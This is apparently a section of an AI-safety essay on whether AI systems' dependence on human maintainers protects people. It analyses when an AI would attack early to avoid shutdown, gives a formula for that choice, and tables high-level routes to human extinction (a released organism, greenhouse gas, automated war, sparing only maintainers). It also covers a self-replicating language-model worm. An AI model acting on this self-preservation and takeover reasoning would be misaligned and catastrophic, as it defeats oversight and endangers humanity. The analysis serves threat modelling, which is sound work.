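The argument relies on deterrence. An AI refrains from killing its maintainers because it foresees that doing so would end its own operation, and because it cares about that. If either condition is missing, dependence on people no longer restrains it.

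A modest system usually fails the first condition. A circuit that launched missiles whenever a warning screen showed an attack would have no representation of the power station that supplied it. A drone running Turchin's find-and-kill loop would attack the technician who charges it if the camera image matched its target. Both systems depend completely on people, but that dependence does not protect people from them.

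A highly intelligent system can fail the second condition if its aims are short-term. Suppose a trading program aims only to maximise profit by Friday. A plan that would cut off its electricity on Saturday would not interfere with that aim. AI Impacts is right that such a program would have little reason to exterminate anyone, but it would not need a reason to do so by accident or on human orders. Sienicki and Sienicki note that autonomous harm does not always need persistence or strategic skill, since a brief action can have lasting consequences.

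Deterrence also depends on what the AI believes. One that wrongly thought its robots could run the grid might attack and then fail along with it. Even an AI with accurate beliefs and long-term aims might attack early if it expected people to stop it first. Let q be its chance of surviving an attack now, and d the chance that people shut it down before it becomes self-sufficient. If it values survival equally either way, attacking now is better when

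q > 1 − d

With a 10% chance of surviving alone, the AI would wait unless it thought people had more than a 90% chance of stopping it. Better oversight raises that chance, which makes a desperate early attack more attractive to the AI. It also makes the attack less likely to work, so this is not a good reason to weaken oversight. But dependence on people is least reliable as a deterrent when an AI has little to lose.

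### Destroying and lasting

A single successful attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe, but an AI population can survive without humans only if every essential task keeps getting done. If somebody makes 1,000 independent attempts at an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If an AI population depends on 1,000 tasks each year, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of failing beyond repair, its chance of surviving one year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of surviving ten years is about 1 in 22,000.

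If every task has an independent, equally reliable backup, the chance of surviving ten years rises to about 99%. Finding a substitute for a missing material or redesigning a part that can no longer be made takes planning and understanding. Intelligence therefore contributes much more to long-term survival than to doing harm, because a system of modest intelligence can destroy a city if it has the right machine but could not work around the loss of a single supplier.

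AIs' dependence on humans can also protect people without acting as a deterrent. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models two populations that affect each other's growth. In the model, AI activity that serves only to copy the AIs harms people, and the harm increases as AIs become more numerous relative to humans. Occasionally, a shock hits all the AIs that share the same technology. How many survive depends on how far people restore them and how far they can restore themselves.

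If the AIs cannot restore themselves at all, the human population never dwindles to zero in this model. As people decline, they restore fewer AIs, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply and the harm to people falls. In one simulation, the AIs multiply, people decline, the AIs collapse and people recover. If human repair stops altogether, the next shock destroys the AIs. The chance of this within one human generation is at least

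1 − (1 − p)^M

where p is the chance of a shock in each AI generation and M is the number of AI generations in a human one. With p = 5% and M = 50, it is about 92%.

The protection disappears once the AIs can restore themselves well enough to outgrow people without help. Lo and Zhao ran one such case 1,000 times from the same starting point, and people came out ahead in 52% of the runs. The outcome depended on chance, because a series of early shocks could slow the AIs long enough for human support to become valuable to them.

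None of the AIs in the model can foresee anything, so this kind of protection could also work against modest systems. But a lack of repairs takes time to weaken an AI, so it would not stop a single machine that could kill billions of people in an afternoon. In the model, harm builds up over generations as AIs multiply, and Lo and Zhao describe the model's treatment of human population growth as deliberately simplified.

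### Whether extinction requires self-sufficiency

Cotra writes that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before wiping out every last person, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". This is convincing if the AIs want to survive. But self-sufficiency isn't physically necessary for killing everyone, because an AI only has to last until the killing no longer needs its help.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe one intermediate case. Countries give drone fleets fixed rules for when to retaliate, a small violation sets off larger and larger responses, and the machines go on fighting as their own populations die. Almost everyone is killed. The drones would have to outlast their owners for a while, but stockpiles could carry them through a war. Other routes need more endurance or less:

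| Route | How long the AI must keep working | What could sustain it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing an organism that spreads by itself | Until the release | Ordinary human industry |
| Making enough heat-trapping gas to leave the Earth uninhabitable | Until enough gas is in the air | Workers who do not know the purpose |
| Fighting an automated war | Months or years | Stocks of fuel, weapons and spare parts |
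| Hunting scattered survivors | Decades or longer | Industry run by machines |

Only hunting down survivors would require an AI to be close to self-sufficient. Shutting down an AI after it had released the organism would not undo the release. However, RAND's doubts about the first two routes still apply, and an AI that had stopped running could not hunt down any survivors.

An AI could also keep some people working to maintain it. It could not kill everyone while it depended on them, but it would need to spare only those workers and the people who supported them. If the two groups totaled 50 million out of eight billion, the AI could kill more than 99% of humanity without losing its maintainers. It might also rule without killing anyone. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical work.

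David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), put human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five. Self-sufficiency would matter most between those two points, because an AI that no longer needed human workers would have one less reason to keep them alive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also considers deaths as a side effect of industrial expansion, which would kill people by default if the AIs cared too little to devote resources to keeping them alive. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a slower version in which machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve.

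### Programs that copy themselves across other people's computers

Some software already spreads without anyone's permission. Clark describes a prototype computer worm, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions, that uses a language model to break into machines and then runs copies of that model on their chips. A full attack, from finding a weakness to installing a copy, succeeded a little over a third of the time. Because the model runs on the hijacked machines, no AI company could stop the worm by closing an account.

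Clark's headline calls such programs "self-sustaining", and they are in the sense that each copy can make more without help from its author. But they rely on people to build the computers they run on, pay for the electricity and replace the parts that fail. So the worm is no closer to self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense than a program that never copies itself.

A worm like this might be very hard for people to remove, but it would stop within days or weeks if they vanished and the grid failed. Its dependence on the grid would not prevent it from damaging the grid. If it spread into a power company's control systems and shut them down, it would cut off its own electricity. To avoid this, it would need some representation of where that electricity came from.
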